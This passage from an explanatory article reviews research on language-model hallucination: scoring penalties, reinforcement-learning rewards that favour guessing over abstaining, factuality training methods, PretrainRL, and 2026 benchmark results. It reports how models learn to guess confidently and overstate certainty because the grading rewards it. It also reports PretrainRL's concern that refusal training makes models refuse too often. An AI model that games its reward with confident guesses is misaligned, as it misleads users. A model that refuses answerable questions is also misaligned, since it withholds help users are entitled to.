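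| Model | Wrong | Wrong with the check | Correct | Correct with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% | 49% | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% | 37% | 34% |

For GPT-5, the check prevented 30 wrong answers for every 7 right ones lost. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject the check for all four models, but any penalty above about half a point per wrong answer would make it worthwhile for all of them.

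The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring stated in the question, which they call an open rubric. The remedy now improved the score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because they used a different remedy there. A model told never to abstain can't gain by abstaining, so they had it pick the better of its two answers instead, which might well raise ordinary accuracy too.

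Stating a one-point penalty made the models more careful even without the check. GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating the penalty is evidently not enough if a model overestimates how likely its guesses are to be right.

### Objections to the scoring argument

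Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search won't eliminate the problem, because some questions, such as those about an unlisted birthday, will always lack an answer that anyone can find. When a search fails, accuracy grading still rewards a guess. They add that recognizing the limits of a model's knowledge can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

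A more serious objection is that users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt mentions scoring but keep guessing when someone asks an everyday question, such as one about a restaurant. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with unstated scoring are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could in principle apply a suitable penalty to each question, but someone would have to judge how bad each error is, since, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator weight limit.

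Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining is crude. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday, and so is a guess that the model labels as a guess, but neither fits neatly into these categories. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges this and defends the three categories as an improvement on grading replies only as right or wrong.

The argument is weakest where it links evaluation scores to model behavior. The proposed link is that developers use the scores to choose data, designs and training methods, and so end up with models that guess. OpenAI's summary of the work says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. This indirect effect is plausible, but the experiments show only which methods the scores would favor. Nobody has changed the scoring of a major leaderboard and measured whether the next models guess less.

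### Reinforcement learning as an exam

In reinforcement learning, scores shape the model directly. Suppose a model writes ten replies to a question it is unsure about. Two are right, four are wrong and four say "I don't know". A common type of algorithm compares each reply's reward with the group average, then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

| Reply | Number | Reward for accuracy only | Compared with average (0.2) | Reward with a penalty of 1 | Compared with average (−0.2) |
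|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Wrong | 4 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.8 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

Training that rewards only accuracy discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. The six guesses together get a net push of +0.8, and the four abstentions get −0.8. Adding the penalty for wrong answers reverses the signs. Developers commonly train reasoning on math and coding problems by checking the final answer. If that check gives no credit for abstaining, it has the same effect as the reward in the accuracy-only column.

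For their 2025 study, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao wrote math problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement learning could cut models' refusal rate on these problems by more than 80%. Making unsolvable problems 10% of the training data restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement also carried over to factual questions.

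That last result matters most for invented details, because spotting a gap in a math problem is a different skill from noticing that one doesn't know a birthday. It suggests that the training changed something general about when the model answers, and that the damage comes from what the training set rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Rewarding accurate text

Developers can also reward accuracy. An early example is *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023. They had a model write several replies to the same request, ranked the replies by how accurate they seemed, and trained the model to prefer the higher-ranked reply in each pair. They estimated accuracy either by checking each claim against reference texts or by using the model's own confidence in the claim, which required no references. The trained model's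 error rate was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions than that of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

The training method was direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))])

Here π is the probability that the model now gives a reply, π₀ is that probability before this training, β sets the strength, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall because the better reply became more likely or because the worse one became less likely.

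Ranking whole replies doesn't settle how much a single false detail should lower a reply's score. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) tested a strict rule, which gives a reward of 1 if a check against retrieved documents finds the entire reply correct, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a description has four details that are each 95% likely to be right and a fifth that is 50% likely to be right. If the details are independent, the expected reward is about 0.41 with the fifth detail and 0.81 without it.

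| Reward | With the fifth detail | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of details that are right | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 1 only if all are right | 0.41 | 0.81 |

Leaving out the guess barely changes the first reward but doubles the second. In tests on Qwen3 reasoning models, the all-or-nothing reward cut hallucination in longer answers by 39.3%. The models also gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, which asks mostly about obscure subjects, and 21.7% fewer on the science questions of GPQA. The researchers found no loss of skill in math, coding or following instructions. A graded reward improved accuracy but made the replies worse in other ways.

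The models had learned to say "I don't know" when their knowledge ran out, which reduces wrong answers without adding right ones. A reply with no details would presumably pass the check every time, so some other part of the training has to preserve useful details. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The reward also depends on how well the checker judges truth. Kang and colleagues' reward models, for instance, could give high scores to unfamiliar claims whether or not they were true.

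A different approach lets the model keep its guess but makes it state how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also from 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues used a reward of the form

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30%, and −0.27 if it states 90%. Honesty about the odds therefore pays, and the researchers report better calibration with no loss of accuracy. Whether this helps a reader depends on whether the number reaches them.

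### PretrainRL and the case against refusal

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, object to any training that teaches models to say "I don't know". They argue that refusal hides the problem, because the model still gives the truth a low probability and some falsehood a high one. They also argue that such training can make models "lazy", so that they refuse too often.

Liu and colleagues trace false answers to lopsided training text. If a corpus mentions 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and only once that brand B's are blue, a model may learn to associate shoes with red regardless of brand, and so output "red" when asked about brand B. To correct this, they collect the wrong answers that a model gives most often to each type of question, then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the true answer over five of those wrong ones.

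With DPO alone, accuracy on PopQA fell from 13.1% to 9.7% for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. When the true answer starts out very unlikely, DPO mostly makes the false answer less likely without making the true one more likely. The full method therefore adds the ordinary pretraining loss on the true answer.

| Model | PopQA before | Ordinary further training | PretrainRL |
|---|---|---|---|
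| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

The gains are large, but they probably reflect how well the method teaches particular facts. The researchers describe training on the same question sets they use for testing and don't mention holding any questions back, so the model should do better after training on the answers. The comparison with ordinary further training is more informative because both methods used the same facts, and PretrainRL does better for all three models.

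The evidence that the models already knew the answers is also weaker than the paper suggests. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, the base model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th among its candidate answers, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. Liu and colleagues read this as a latent memory, but a model that had never come across the province could have guessed the answer by repeating the name in the question.

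The name *PretrainRL* is also slightly misleading, because the method takes finished base models and trains them further. The researchers argue that this is the right stage for it because later training makes a model's knowledge rigid, but on PopQA the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B gained almost as much as the base model (22.5 points versus 24.6).

Other abilities suffered somewhat. The table shows scores for Qwen3 4B on five general benchmarks.

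| Benchmark | Before | After PretrainRL | After ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 50.8 | 49.1 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (exams in English) | 52.4 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| MATH | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 83.6 | 81.0 | 0.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.8 | 66.1 | 4.0 |

Four of the five scores fell. Liu and colleagues see no noticeable overall decline, but the drop of almost six points on BBH seems noticeable. Ordinary fine-tuning led to far lower scores, so low that the model may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format, as in the medical fine-tuning study described earlier.

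The objection that refusing teaches a model nothing is correct. But after PretrainRL, Qwen3 4B still failed to answer 62% of the PopQA questions correctly, and on those it can only guess or abstain. A developer could use better training for facts the corpus contains and abstention for the rest.

### Where models stand at the end of 2026

Artificial Analysis has tested the newest models on AA-Omniscience, which calculates hallucination rate only over the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October 2026, the firm reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, a post from November, reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

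OpenAI's GPT-5 had a rate of 81% a year earlier. The spread between companies is now much wider than that improvement. If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would answer about 24% of all questions wrongly, and one with a rate of 4% would answer fewer than 2% wrongly. A low rate isn't proof of good judgment, because a model could achieve it by refusing to answer whenever it had the slightest doubt. But Carbon ranked first on the firm's overall index when that post appeared, so a model can evidently guess rarely and still lead a leaderboard. This somewhat weakens the claim that leaderboards force developers to build models that guess.

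Invented references, long the best-known kind of hallucination, have become much rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published claims about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One claim came from a 2023 study, which found that 55% of the works cited by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a citation, though some models still do.

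Queen and Zou classify the old finding as expired, meaning the trend across models has fallen to a fifth of the original effect or less. Taken literally, that could still allow about 11% of citations to be fake. Models that could search the web may have looked the works up, while models working from memory must have become better at recalling titles or at leaving out the ones they can't recall. Either would fit Kalai and Vempala's view that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references, as there is for facts such as what someone ate for lunch.

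Other kinds of invention have been harder to eliminate. Queen and Zou found that models still made up names of software packages and hallucinated in niche subjects, though less than before.

Longer conversations on difficult subjects are harder still. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The benchmark counts a claim as hallucinated if its reference fails or the cited source doesn't support it, so a model can cite only real works and still do badly. Search only halved the rate, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how a model uses the sources it finds. Opus 4.5 is a year old, and newer models may do better.
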